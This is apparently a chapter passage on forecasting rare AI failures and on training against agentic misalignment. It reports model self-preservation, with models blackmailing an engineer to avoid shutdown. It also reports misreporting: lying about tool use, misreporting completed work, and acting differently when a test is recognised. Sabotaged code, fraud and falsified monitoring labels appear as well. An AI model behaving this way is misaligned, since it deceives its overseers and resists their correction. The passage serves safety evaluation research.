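### Extrapolating to rare failures

Some failures are serious even when they are rare. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 test emails without revealing another patient's records. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then about 0.3%, which allows up to about 3,000 leaks in a million emails.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability $p$ that a test request produces the bad behaviour, which gives more information than recording whether it did so in a single run. A request that produces the behaviour in one run out of 10,000 is riskier than one that does so in one out of a billion, but both would almost certainly look safe in a single run. The researchers can often calculate $p$ directly from the probabilities that the model gives to each word of a particular harmful answer.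 Otherwise they sample many answers and count how many show the behaviour.

They then look at how the riskiest requests behave as the number of requests grows. Each probability gets a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of requests with a score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that for many distributions the upper end follows a straight line:

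$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

where $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S=1/n$ gives the score that one request in $n$ will exceed, and converting it back gives the corresponding probability $Q(n)$:

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

So each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, $-\ln Q$ is 12 for the riskiest one in 100 and 9 for the riskiest one in 1,000. The factor is then 0.75.

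| One request in | $-\ln Q$ | Chance of the bad behaviour is at least | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% | measured |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.012% | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.63% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 3.80 | 2.2% | forecast |

Even the worst request in the test looks nearly harmless, but among a million requests, one is forecast to produce the bad behaviour about once in every 45 attempts.

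Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high. Errors were much smaller for forecasts of how often a model would choose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions, with predicted and actual probabilities differing by 0.05 on average.

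The method accounts for the difference in scale between test and use but not for distribution shift, because it assumes that the requests in both come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because Jones and colleagues drew both sets of requests from the same pool. In practice, attackers adapt their requests to the model, and users find new things to do with it. The forecasts also covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, while popular services receive billions of requests.

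### Forecasts checked after release

A developer can make a test resemble real use by building it from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an older ChatGPT model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it instead. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using tools. The share of bad replies served as a forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release, which the researchers checked by grading real conversations in the same way. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the release. They also made the same comparison retrospectively for earlier models.

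When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. These figures cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods measure. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right 84% of the time. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

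That correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecast of no change from the previous model would also correlate strongly with the outcome. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with this forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation did no better overall (p = 0.66) and was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven kinds changed in rate by at least a factor of 1.5, and the simulation was closer for eight of these, but nobody knows before release which kinds will change that much. The simulation seems most useful as a warning that some rates are about to change, which a no-change forecast cannot give.

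The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation software and the real service. When Williams and colleagues allowed for these differences, the largest remaining error for any kind of misbehaviour was a factor of about 2.5.

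Simulation is unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it.

Real conversations also help because language models, unlike the X-ray classifier, can often recognise a test and may behave differently in one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

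Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. For three GPT-5 models, the forecasts were on average within about a factor of three of the real rates. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as fabricating facts or misreporting completed work, than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, so agent use is the kind of use it represents least well.

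For agents, the simulation also has to reproduce the tools. An unreleased model can't safely work on live systems, because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. A second model then saw a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. A hospital could run a similar test with old emails and a copy of its booking system.

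### Training on the test and training on principles

Developers also train models to behave well, and good behavior, like accuracy, can fail to carry over to new situations. In the *Agentic misalignment* experiments, Anthropic put models in fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the later *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the main cause was that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so the models had learned how to behave in conversation but not when acting as agents with tools.

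Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated examples of a model resisting temptation in dilemmas similar to those it would be tested on. Its rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with a larger set of 85 million tokens (word fragments).

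They then tried quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, without tools or a dilemma of its own. Three million tokens of such advice improved test results as much as the 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas.

In a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misconduct, training on test-like dilemmas didn't reduce misconduct, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Two released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike Claude Opus 4.5, was trained on test-like dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

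When a model has been trained on cases like those in a test, its low score is still accurate for the test's dilemmas but no longer indicates how it will behave in others. Contamination causes a similar problem in benchmarks.

It is less clear why the advice worked so well. Kutasov and colleagues believe it teaches principles instead of single actions. But they also had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The quality of the answers therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of situation, and an equally careful rewrite of the test-like examples might have narrowed the gap. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs, neither of which resembles the tests, also cut the blackmail rate in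 one experiment from 65% to 19%.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This looks like the kind of shortcut the X-ray classifiers learned. The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so part of the model's good behavior seems to have depended on a cue from training. A developer can test for this by changing the name and counting how many decisions change, as with markers on an X-ray.

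Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and caution that their audit covers a finite set of failures. In July 2026 Anthropic published four further case studies, in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. Developers can't estimate a failure rate from four cases, but they can add them to their tests for the next model, as long as they keep the cases out of its training.
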